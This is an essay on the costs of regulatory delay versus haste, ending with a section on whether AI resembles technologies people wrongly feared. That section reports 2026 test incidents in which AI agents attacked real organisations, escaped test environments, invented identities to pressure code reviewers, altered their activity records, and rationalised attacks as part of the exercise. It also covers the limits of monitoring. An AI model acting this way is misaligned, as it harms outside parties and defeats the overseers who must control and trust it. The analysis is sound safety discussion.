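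The FDA cannot use such totals to decide how strict to be with a particular drug. By convention, a trial may have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of leading to the approval of a drug that does nothing. The working paper *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) replaces that convention with a calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a later version of the analysis.

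1. Score the severity of each disease between 0 and 1, using the deaths and disability it causes among the people who have it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05.
2. Score the side effects of a useless drug in the same way. The score is 0.07 for every disease.
3. Add the harm done during the trial. Some volunteers take a useless drug, and if the drug works, everybody else has to wait for it. Each extra 1,000 patients in each half of the trial count as 4 per cent of the loss from rejecting a good drug altogether.
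4. Choose the size of the trial and the standard of proof that together make the expected harm as small as possible.

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
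| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

By this standard, the usual rule is far too strict for people with pancreatic cancer and too lax for people with diabetes. A dying patient with no other treatment loses little by trying a drug that fails, but someone with a milder disease could easily end up worse off.

The most doubtful assumption is that a drug entering the trial has an even chance of working. With those odds, about 78 per cent of the pancreatic cancer drugs approved under the 27.9 per cent rule would work. If only one candidate in ten worked, the share would fall to about 28 per cent, and a stricter rule would be better. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every useless drug has equally severe side effects, although a cancer drug is often much more toxic than a diabetes pill.

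### Nuclear power

The largest estimate of the harm from delay concerns nuclear power. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, construction of nuclear power stations slowed sharply, mostly in democracies. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that the slowdown led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, because countries burned fossil fuels instead and people breathed the smoke.

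Makarin and colleagues compare growth before and after the accident and calculate that it left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants. Satellite images from 2001 onwards show that the haze over a city falls by more than 15 per cent after a nearby plant opens. They use this to estimate the gain in life expectancy for the people living there, which comes to about 816,000 years of life for each plant.

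The calculation assumes that construction would have continued at its old pace for another 38 years. That is hard to believe, at least for the United States, where the extrapolation implies 173 missing plants. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors by the end of the 1970s, after costs rose and electricity demand grew more slowly than they had expected. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) likewise treats the accident as only one of the industry's troubles. Makarin and colleagues warn readers not to take their figure literally, and could not estimate how many meltdowns the missing plants might have caused.

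Even so, the figure could be much too high without changing the conclusion. Suppose the true loss was 1 per cent of their estimate, or about 3.2 million years of life. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of United Nations agencies and governments, put the accident's eventual toll among the most exposed people at up to 4,000 deaths. If each person who died lost 30 years of life, it would take more than 25 such accidents to cause the same loss. If Chernobyl eventually kills ten times as many people, as some scientists believe, it would take about three. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that building at full speed might have led to one or two more such accidents. These sums leave out the abandoned land and the cleanup costs, which were enormous.

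Blaming the whole slowdown on caution would also be unfair. Makarin and colleagues found that American fossil fuel companies gave more money to politicians after Chernobyl, and that the recipients then voted against nuclear power more often on important bills. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions made more speeches against it. It is also unclear whether the slowdown made nuclear power safer, because democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents than new ones.

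The German shutdown gives much better evidence because the reactors already existed. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany closed roughly half of its nuclear capacity. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, found that coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost power. Their first estimate, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from 1,100 extra deaths a year due to air pollution. The published version puts the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

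Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that he and his colleagues trained a computer model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict how much electricity each German plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran it with the closed reactors still working. This requires guessing how the electricity market would have developed over several years, including how many wind and solar farms people would have built. The benefits of closure are even harder to measure, because they are accidents that did not happen and waste that nobody had to store. But the 2019 paper found that even the largest estimates of these benefits were far below the cost.

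*Implications of energy and CO2 emission changes in Japan and Germany* (2019) uses a different counterfactual, in which the two countries cut coal and gas after Fukushima and kept their reactors. The study argues that this would have prevented many deaths, even though emissions rose less than one might expect because renewable power grew quickly and people used no more energy than before. A German official who compares pollution in 2019 only with pollution in 2010, and not with what Germany could have achieved, may therefore greatly underestimate the harm from the closures.

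In Japan, the extra deaths came mainly from higher electricity prices. When the reactors closed, Japan imported more fuel, which raised prices, and people used less electricity in cold weather. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi conclude that the higher prices probably killed more people within four years than the accident did. They reach this conclusion by extending their results from the places they studied to the whole country.

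By one estimate, the accident's toll consists of about 130 deaths that scientists expect from radiation and 1,232 from the evacuation. Either side of the argument could cite the evacuation deaths. An opponent of nuclear power would say that the evacuees died because of a reactor accident, while someone who thinks the authorities moved too many frail old people would blame excessive caution.

People in each of these countries still wanted electricity after they turned against reactors. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues more generally that holding a technology in place does not stop society from changing. Most opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but their opposition often led to more coal use.

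### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is rice genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds between 250,000 and 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists developed a prototype in 1999, but by 2014 no country had approved the rice for farmers to grow.

Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India alone lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay. They used Arrow and Fisher's option value model to work backwards from the delay to the feared costs that would have justified it. Indian officials would have had to believe that the rice might do at least $199 million of damage a year. The model cannot show whether the officials believed this or were merely afraid of protests.

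The estimate assumes that farmers could have started growing Golden Rice in 2002. Critics such as the anthropologist Glenn Stone reply that the rice was not ready by then, and that the plants had problems unrelated to regulation. When Indian breeders later crossed one early version with a popular local variety, the plants came out pale and stunted. Wesseler and Zilberman also assume that farmers would have adopted the rice gradually, so most of the estimated benefit comes near the end of the decade, and starting five years later would remove more than half of the total.

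*Golden Rice* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2016) answers that regulation was one reason the rice was not ready. Each successful insertion of the new genes needs its own approval, so developers worked on one at a time. If approval had been cheaper, they could have tested many at once and dropped those that produced stunted plants early. This is plausible, but it makes the counterfactual even more speculative, because we have to imagine a different research programme as well as a different government decision.

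Critics also say that vitamin pills, fortified food and better diets can correct vitamin A deficiency. Wesseler and Zilberman agree that cheap alternatives would make the rice unnecessary, but point out that the deficiency remained common in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa even though the alternatives had existed for years.

The public argument has been cruder than the research. Scientific American's *Golden Rice Opponents Should Be Held Accountable for Health Problems* attributes the loss of the 1.4 million years of life to opposition. Project Syndicate's *A Golden Rice Opportunity* says that about eight million children died from vitamin A deficiency during 12 years of delay and asks whether opponents are partly responsible. But the rice would not have saved all of these children, because many lived in places where people eat little rice, and others would have died before any farmer near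 them had the seeds.

The Philippines approved the rice for commercial growing in 2021, but in 2024 a court there revoked the permit.

### Covid-19 vaccines

The American company Moderna designed its Covid vaccine by 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic code. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. In January the vaccine was a design that nobody had tested or knew how to make in large quantities, though some people conclude from these dates that it existed for eleven months while millions died.

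The regulators moved much faster than usual. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that accelerated approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits" through its effects on health and the economy. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million Covid deaths in their first year of use, compared with having no vaccine. The question for critics of delay is how much of this benefit could have come sooner.

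In March 2020, the bioethicist Nir Eyal and two colleagues proposed human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines. Researchers would give a vaccine or a placebo to perhaps a hundred young, healthy volunteers, deliberately expose all of them to the virus, and have a clear result within weeks. In an ordinary trial, researchers wait until enough of their tens of thousands of volunteers fall ill in daily life.

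A challenge trial could have saved time only if researchers had been ready by the summer of 2020, and they first had to grow a suitable strain of the virus and find out how much of it to give people. British scientists began the world's first Covid challenge study in March 2021, with 36 unvaccinated volunteers. About half of them caught the disease, and none became seriously ill. The ordinary trials had finished long before then, and had taken only about three and a half months to go from the start of the final stage to the first results. Supporters can argue that governments should have started preparing a year earlier. But a challenge trial in young people would not have shown how well the vaccine protected old people, and it would have been too small to find rare side effects.

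Manufacturing also limited how many lives faster approval could save. Pfizer announced that its vaccine worked on 9 November 2020, and the FDA authorised it on 11 December. Around 50,000 Americans died of Covid in between. Authorising the vaccine on the day of the announcement would have saved only a small share of them, because there were few doses and the vaccine took a couple of weeks to protect people. Still, the first doses were meant for nursing homes, where death rates were very high, so using them three weeks earlier would probably have saved thousands of lives. If everything had happened a month earlier, including manufacturing, many more would have been saved. Countries reported about 400,000 Covid deaths in January 2021.

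### Thalidomide, lead, asbestos and CFCs

The best-known case of haste is thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe deformities before the company withdrew it in 1961. In the United States, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for more evidence and never approved it. But American doctors had already given out samples as an experiment, and 17 American children are known to have been affected.

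West Germany had roughly 5,000 thalidomide victims in a population of 56 million. At the same rate, the United States would have had about 16,000. That figure probably overstates how many cases Kelsey prevented, since Germans could at first buy the drug without a prescription and Americans would have needed one.

Thalidomide fits the case for default caution very well, because Kelsey's delay protected people from a harm she didn't know about. She had read that the drug damaged the nerves of adults, but nobody at the FDA knew that it harmed unborn children. The delay worked because people elsewhere were taking the drug in the meantime, and their use revealed the harm. If every country had waited, the danger might have stayed hidden until one of them allowed the drug.

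Congress passed the 1962 law largely because of thalidomide, but Peltzman points out that the FDA had kept the drug off the market under the previous law. The case therefore supports checking that drugs are safe, but it is much weaker evidence for the long effectiveness trials that followed.

Leaded petrol did less harm to each victim but reached almost everyone. In 1921, an American chemist discovered that a lead compound made engines run more smoothly. In 1924, five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey, and several doctors warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A government committee studied drivers and garage workers for some months, found no good reason for a ban and recommended more research. The United States did not begin to phase out leaded petrol until the 1970s.

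The sociologist Michael McFarland and two colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 each. They combined surveys of lead in people's blood with records of petrol sales. Because the surveys began in 1976, the researchers had to infer earlier exposure from sales alone. The link between lead and intelligence also comes from studies of children whose lives differed in other ways. However, it is unusually easy to believe that the harm could have been avoided, because engineers already knew that alcohol could do much the same job as lead, so refusing lead would not have meant giving up cars.

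British factory inspectors described the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898, and Britain banned the last common form of it in 1999. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban there in 1965, when scientists suspected but had not proved that asbestos caused a cancer called mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion. The study assumes that a government would have acted on a suspicion and that builders could have managed without asbestos. Asbestos also prevented fires, and the replacements available in 1965 might have been worse at this than today's.

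In 1928, chemists developed CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They were safer than earlier refrigerants, which could poison people or explode. A cautious regulator could have tested CFCs for years and still approved them, because nobody thought to look for damage to the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Two chemists predicted the damage in 1974. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, before scientists had settled what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

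The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. The estimate covers more than a century and assumes that companies would otherwise have kept increasing production of the gases, so it deserves some of the same doubt as the figure of 389 missing nuclear plants. A quick response to a specific warning protected people here. A presumption against new gases in 1928 would have left people with the dangerous old refrigerators for longer, and probably would not have revealed the problem.

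### The search for false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected cases of this kind in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 report with a second volume in 2013. The first volume has 14 case studies, including asbestos, CFCs and mad cow disease, and in most of them governments ignored good warnings for years. But the editors deliberately chose hazards that people understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them, and a list of proven hazards will make warnings look reliable.

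The editors knew this, and they also looked for false alarms, cases in which a government had acted out of caution against a danger that turned out not to exist. They found none they thought solid enough to include. For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, and accepted only four. One was the swine flu scare of 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. Another was the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats through a process that does not occur in humans.

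Only four of the 88 cases counted as false alarms largely because the definition was narrow, so the result is weaker evidence for caution than it may seem. Hansen and Tickner excluded cases where the danger was real, where scientists were still arguing about it, where nobody had regulated the product, or where regulation had merely exchanged one risk for another. By this definition, closing the German reactors was not a false alarm, because reactors can melt down, even if the coal that replaced them killed far more people. Delaying a good drug for five years because the FDA wanted to rule out a side effect that sometimes occurs would not count either.

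False alarms are also difficult to prove. Once a government bans a product, companies have little reason to pay for research that might clear it, so scientists are still arguing about many cases. Precaution can itself mean acting in haste, as in the swine flu campaign, when officials rushed out a vaccine because they feared what would happen if they waited.

### Why nobody can add it all up

The costs of delay and haste are hard to compare, partly because one study counts years of life, another IQ points and a third euros. A more serious problem is that victims of haste are easier to identify than victims of delay. A mother who took thalidomide could learn what had harmed her child, but nobody can name the Germans who died because of the reactor closures, since air pollution also kills people in countries that kept their reactors.

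This affects what officials do as well as what historians count. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA has an incentive to delay, because newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die waiting for a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". Deschenes gives a similar reason for the popularity of Germany's nuclear phase-out, which 81 per cent of residents supported in a 2015 survey. Many of them remembered the fear after Chernobyl, but few could have connected a death from heart disease with a particular coal plant.

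The record also has gaps that favour the other side. Suppose regulators consider 100 technologies, of which 10 would do great harm. They stop 20, including eight of the harmful ones. Later generations will know about the two disasters that got through. They may find out that some of the 12 harmless technologies the regulators stopped were safe, if another country tried them. They will know least about the eight disasters that the regulators prevented, and may well count a few of them as false alarms. Without knowing about those eight, nobody can judge whether the regulators did a good job.

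Some lost benefits can't be identified either. For example, no one can name the 25 drugs a year that Peltzman estimated were missing, because companies never developed them. The best evidence therefore comes from cases in which two countries made different choices, as the United States and West Germany did with thalidomide. If every country makes the same choice, no such comparison is possible.

Each side can choose the cases that suit it. Accelerationists cite nuclear power and the drug lag, while defenders of default caution cite asbestos and lead. Both lists are accurate, but neither is a random sample, so the length of a list shows little more than how hard someone has looked. A fair sample would start from decisions, such as every product regulators considered in a given year, and follow all of them regardless of the outcome. The study of faster drug reviews comes closest to this.

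### Where delay has cost the most

Regulators have erred in both directions, sometimes with the same rule: the 2.5 per cent standard errs one way for pancreatic cancer and the other for diabetes. The most convincing losses from delay occurred when people already had good evidence of the benefit and a fair idea of the worst that could happen. Waiting another year in such cases does a lot of harm and teaches people little. German reactors, for example, had run for decades, and even a bad accident would have been limited. The Covid vaccine had passed a large trial, and doctors could stop using it if a serious side effect appeared.

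The estimates are much weaker for technologies that nobody had yet made to work, such as Golden Rice in 2002. Practolol is another reason for caution here, because it did help heart patients and still had to be withdrawn.

Haste has done the most damage when harm appeared slowly and nearly everyone was exposed before anyone could be sure of the danger. Mesothelioma often develops 30 or 40 years after a person breathes in asbestos dust, and asbestos is still in the walls of many buildings. CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades after factories stop making them. A short delay before these products were first sold would have revealed neither danger, but governments could have acted much sooner on the warnings they received about asbestos and lead. Whether either group of cases is a guide to AI depends on how limited AI's dangers are and how early they would appear.

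## Does AI belong with the technologies we were wrong to fear?

AI belongs only partly with the technologies we were wrong to fear. Much of what goes wrong with AI, such as bad medical advice, resembles the faults of ordinary products, which people can notice and correct. But during tests in 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked real people and organisations outside the test, and one agent altered the record of what it had done. Reactors and medicines don't act this way, so their history is a weak guide to the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, even if it is a good guide to what people lose by refusing useful technology.

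### Choosing a record

Suppose an insurer wants to know how likely a man of fifty is to die within ten years. Five per cent of all men his age do, but he smokes, and the figure for smokers is 15 per cent. He also runs marathons. The insurer has files on only 12 other men of fifty who smoke and run marathons, and all of them survived. That is weak evidence that he is safe, because there would be a 7 per cent chance of all 12 surviving even if the true death rate for such men were 20 per cent. Narrowing the class excludes men who are unlike him, but it can leave too few to estimate his risk reliably.

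Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. It is usually seen as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency, but the philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that most other useful accounts of probability have a version of it. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we always state what a probability is relative to. The man's risk is 5 per cent given his age and 15 per cent given his age and his smoking, and these figures don't contradict each other. But the insurer can charge only one premium, and Hájek concedes that she still has to decide which figure to act on.

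AI belongs to at least five classes, and their records point in different directions.

| Reference class | Its record | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet | Large benefits over decades, with disruption that societies survived | Go ahead, and expect the economy to change slowly |
| Regulated medicines | Most candidates fail in trials, and most approved drugs do more good than harm | Test it first, but count the patients who die waiting |
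| Nuclear power | A few serious accidents, and many more deaths from the fossil fuels people burned instead | Fear may do more damage than the technology |
| Dangerous pathogens | Several have leaked from laboratories, and a single release can spread worldwide | Contain it strictly, because one failure may be enough |
| The arrival of a more capable species or state | Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived, and empires conquered many weaker states | People may lose control of their future |

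Someone who already has a conclusion in mind can pick the row that supports it. All five comparisons also have obvious faults. Restricting a deadly virus deprives the public of very little, whereas restricting AI could deprive it of a great deal. Neanderthals did not design modern humans or train them to be helpful, and conquered peoples had no chance to test the invaders beforehand. AI already helps engineers build its successors, but a new drug does not help chemists invent the next one.

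### The nuclear comparison

Scott Aaronson, in a comparison of AI and nuclear power that Scott Alexander quotes at length in Astral Codex Ten, says he has never read of an anti-nuclear activist who had the slightest doubt. When executives insisted that reactors were different from bombs, activists replied that executives would say that. Aaronson adds that no reactor could meet the activists' standard of safety, because if one was cheap enough to compete, they took that as proof that its builders had not made it safe enough. People who warn about AI are often just as sure of themselves, and AI companies' assurances are just as self-serving, so an onlooker learns little from either side's confidence.

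Alexander doesn't think he and Aaronson really disagree. He reads Aaronson as criticising people who would ban AI because it might spread misinformation, rather than as laughing at the idea of a catastrophe. Alexander judges AI on its specifics because all other technologies "fail in predictable and limited ways". A faulty AI that simply exploded would be no worse than a faulty aeroplane, but he is afraid of one that seems to work so well that nobody notices the fault until there are millions of copies.

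Alexander describes other technologies too generously. When companies began putting CFCs in refrigerators, nobody foresaw that the gases would damage the ozone layer, and the damage reached far beyond the places where people used them. A more defensible claim would be that other technologies do not conceal their faults from people looking for them.

He also admits that the opponents of every technology may have an argument for why the one they oppose is the exception, which is one reason he falls back on the argument against staking everything on one bet. Opponents of nuclear power could argue that it was exceptional because radiation is invisible, the waste lasts for thousands of years, and some of the same materials can go into bombs.

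We can work out roughly how much a special story should count. Suppose that of every hundred technologies people have feared as much as AI, one deserved it. Now we get a piece of evidence that is 20 times likelier if AI is dangerous than if it is safe. The probability that AI is dangerous becomes

(0.01 × 20) ÷ (0.01 × 20 + 0.99) = 0.17

or 17 per cent. But if clever people can invent a frightening story about any technology, then the existence of a story is about as likely either way, and the probability stays at 1 per cent. The class we start from also continues to matter. If one such technology in ten had deserved the fear, the same evidence would give 69 per cent.

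Knowing how a technology works is most useful when it works in a new way. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War, was certain the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy said this as an expert in explosives who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well. But every explosive he had known released its energy through a chemical reaction, so he could not judge a chain reaction in uranium from their record. The physicists who disagreed with him could explain which materials would split and why.

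People who fear superintelligence cannot yet explain the danger in that kind of detail. Nielsen gives three reasons why they may never be able to. If a human can describe a route to disaster, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning would also lead people to prevent the disaster, so it would never be confirmed. And responsible people hesitate to publish a workable plan for killing everyone. These are fair explanations for the missing detail, but they don't make the danger any more likely, because someone who believed in an imaginary danger could offer the same explanations.

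### Is "technology" one kind of thing?

Many people who are relaxed about AI judge it by the record of technology as a whole, arguing that technology has turned out well and that critics have always thought their own case was different. One objection is that "technology" covers ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and nerve gas, which have hardly anything in common except that people made them. Enthusiasts tend to leave weapons off the list of successes, and governments have restricted chemical weapons for decades without obviously slowing progress. AI might belong with weapons as easily as with ploughs, and a sufficiently advanced system might have more in common with an alien intelligence than with either.

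An enthusiast can answer that "technology is good" is a rule of thumb, like "lying is wrong", that gives way to strong enough evidence. This is reasonable, but like default caution it is a presumption, and it puts the burden of proof on those who urge caution. The two sides would then have to argue about which presumption has the better record for changes this large.

Another answer is that nobody has a superintelligence to examine, so an honest estimate has to come from the widest class of technologies we have. The supporting example is a bone marrow transplant that kills two patients in three. A patient who will certainly die without it should accept, even though she cannot tell whether she will survive. But the example undermines the argument, because doctors know the death rate from counting patients with the same disease who had the same operation. They did not average over all medical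 treatments, including aspirin and sticking plasters, which would have given a much lower death rate.

Someone can expect AI to turn out well, like the technologies we were wrong to fear, and still want to slow it down. She might think there is a 90 per cent chance that AI will be the best thing people ever make and a 10 per cent chance that it will kill them, and she may consider 10 per cent much too high.

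The record may also help predict how societies will respond to AI. Some AI optimists believe that societies regulate most technologies too heavily, and they find it hard to name even one that is clearly regulated too lightly. They expect AI to be overregulated even if nobody campaigns for more rules, so they think such campaigns would make the problem worse.

Nuclear power and drugs for fatal diseases support this view, but leaded petrol and asbestos are plain exceptions, and many scientists would add experiments that make viruses more infectious. Governments have often regulated the same kind of product too lightly at first and too heavily afterwards. West Germany let a company sell thalidomide without a prescription, and the scandal helped to produce an American law that kept good drugs from patients. Someone who expects heavy regulation of AI may therefore be right about the long run and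 wrong about the next few years. With most products, a society that regulates too late can still recover, but it could not recover from a catastrophe, so heavier regulation afterwards would not help.

### What happened in the tests

Nuclear power has a fairly good record for reasons we can identify. An accident affects one region, instruments detect it, and operators can shut down similar reactors. Building another reactor takes years, which gives engineers time to learn from the last one. A reactor also has no goals. The events of 2026 provide some evidence of how far these conditions hold for AI.

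In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked AI agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 of the 122. The other models took unauthorised action in one of their 79 runs.

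*英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控*, by the journalist 吕 (2026), describes the most serious case. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It studied the project's code reviewers and invented several online identities to press them for approval. When someone questioned the code, the agent altered the record of its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human reviewer then spotted the code and rejected it.

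Other companies' tests also went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, stresses that no model had decided to break out. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that on the day AISI published its report, OpenAI disclosed two further escapes, one into a real website.

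**Are the failures limited?** So far they have been. In an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) found that the July incident caused no harm in the outside world. But the harm an AI system can do depends on its abilities, which are growing, whereas the amount of fuel in a reactor limits how badly it can fail. Nielsen argues that these growing abilities would be dangerous even if every system obeyed its user. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain weapons that could kill nearly everyone, and a very capable, perfectly obedient AI might have helped it succeed. He thinks science will probably discover what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would bring them sooner. In this respect AI looks more like research on pathogens than like nuclear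 power.

**Can people see them?** They can see some, sooner or later. AISI began its test on 25 July and noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the 28th. Anthropic took longer. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a January incident that staff found in August while collecting files for METR, an outside evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Seven months is quick compared with the decades it took to recognise what asbestos does to people. The second search is reassuring, but less so because Claude did much of the checking. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that an automatic filter picked out, and it may have overlooked behaviour that Claude models tend to excuse.

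That worry has some basis. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. They suggest that such bad justifications could make models harder to monitor. In December 2026, AISI reported that oversight was becoming harder in general, partly because the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

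**Can people undo them?** AISI contained its agents within about an hour of discovering what they had done. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers much faster than Germany could replace a power station. It loses this advantage if it has published the model for anyone to download, or if hospitals and banks depend on the model. The company also has to know that something is wrong before it will switch the model off.

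Faults in AI can spread quickly because companies can release a new version to millions of people in a day, and every copy has the same faults. In 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and produce violent abuse for hours before the company withdrew it. The company soon restored the chatbot, and people kept using it. The fault was easy to see and remove only because the chatbot displayed it publicly.

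**Does the system pursue ends of its own?** The evidence on this question is the hardest to interpret. The agents in July seem to have been trying to solve the puzzle the testers had set. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This falls far short of a secret wish to rule the world, but a narrow task was enough to make an agent invent people and tamper with evidence, so the dangerous behaviour doesn't require grand ambition. Simple ignorance doesn't explain it either. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

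A sceptic can fairly point out that the testers had asked for hacking, turned off the filters and left a way out of the test environment. AISI itself thinks its test design contributed to the incident, which it does not call an escape. The rate of misbehaviour in such a test is weak evidence of how often the assistant on somebody's phone misbehaves. It is also unclear whether the problem is getting better or worse. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its simulations, although they also remarked more often that they were being tested. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model attacked more often than its two predecessors.

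The incidents are thus evidence that AI is dangerous, but they are not 20 times more likely if it is, because clumsy early products might have behaved in much the same way even if engineers were soon to fix the problem. If the incidents are three times more likely in a world where AI is dangerous, they raise a starting probability of 1 per cent to about 3 per cent. They weaken the analogy with nuclear power more than the belief that AI will turn out well, because an AI system might conceal evidence from investigators and a reactor cannot.

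### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for comparing AI with earlier inventions. They object to treating AI as a separate species. They are not predicting that it will matter little, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

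Their argument depends on the difference between inventing something and using it.

1. AI does most of its good and harm when people put it to use, not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Where mistakes are costly, people adopt it slowly. One widely used program for detecting sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests and then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each improvement had to prove itself on the road before engineers could safely attempt the next.
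3. So rapid progress in the laboratory does not produce equally rapid change outside it, and people have time to develop ways of auditing, monitoring and controlling AI systems.
4. Safety should then depend mostly on defences in the outside world. We deal with fraudulent email by filtering it and warning people, and we don't expect word processors to refuse to write it.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds nearly the opposite view. Its scenario *AI 2027* describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The group's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the boldest users, not the most careful ones, determine how quickly AI is adopted. Hospitals may hesitate for years over a sepsis program, but one survey found that 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without asking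 their hospital.

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated something like this, noting that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but that it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours are a poor measure of influence, since a government official could get an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. More importantly, it argues, AI companies themselves adopt new models immediately. If AI speeds up AI research, the companies may have built something far more powerful by the time hospitals have approved one system, and the hospitals' caution will not have protected anyone from it.

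The two groups also disagree about reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an insurer can price the risk of a car accident because there have been many similar ones, whereas AI catastrophe has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. They conclude that the probabilities people quote for it are personal judgments, often differing by a factor of ten or more, and that governments should not base policy on them. They also class AI with electricity, which is consistent with this argument if they use electricity's history only to judge how quickly people adopt a technology, and not to estimate the chance that AI ends in disaster.

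The AI Futures Project replies that skilled forecasters have differed by a factor of ten about nuclear war too, and nobody thinks governments should ignore nuclear war. It also recalls a distinction the economist Tyler Cowen drew in early March 2020 between two ways of thinking about Covid. "Base-raters" knew that most outbreaks that cause alarm come to little, and expected the same of this one. "Growthers" looked at how fast cases were multiplying and correctly expected a pandemic. The group concedes that it chose a favourable example, and that the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet would favour the base-raters. It asks only that we not treat deep uncertainty as evidence of safety.

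That request is reasonable, and Narayanan and Kapoor could grant it without accepting any particular probability of catastrophe. They could reply that deep uncertainty is not evidence of danger either. The Covid example also supports inside knowledge less than it seems to, because the growthers were using a record too, the number of cases over the previous few weeks.

The positions have since moved closer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They accept that slowing down can buy useful time, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects. They also criticise people who defend existing institutions as an end in themselves, for example by resisting self-driving cars that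 are safer than human drivers. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, they want to know how to make the trials faster.

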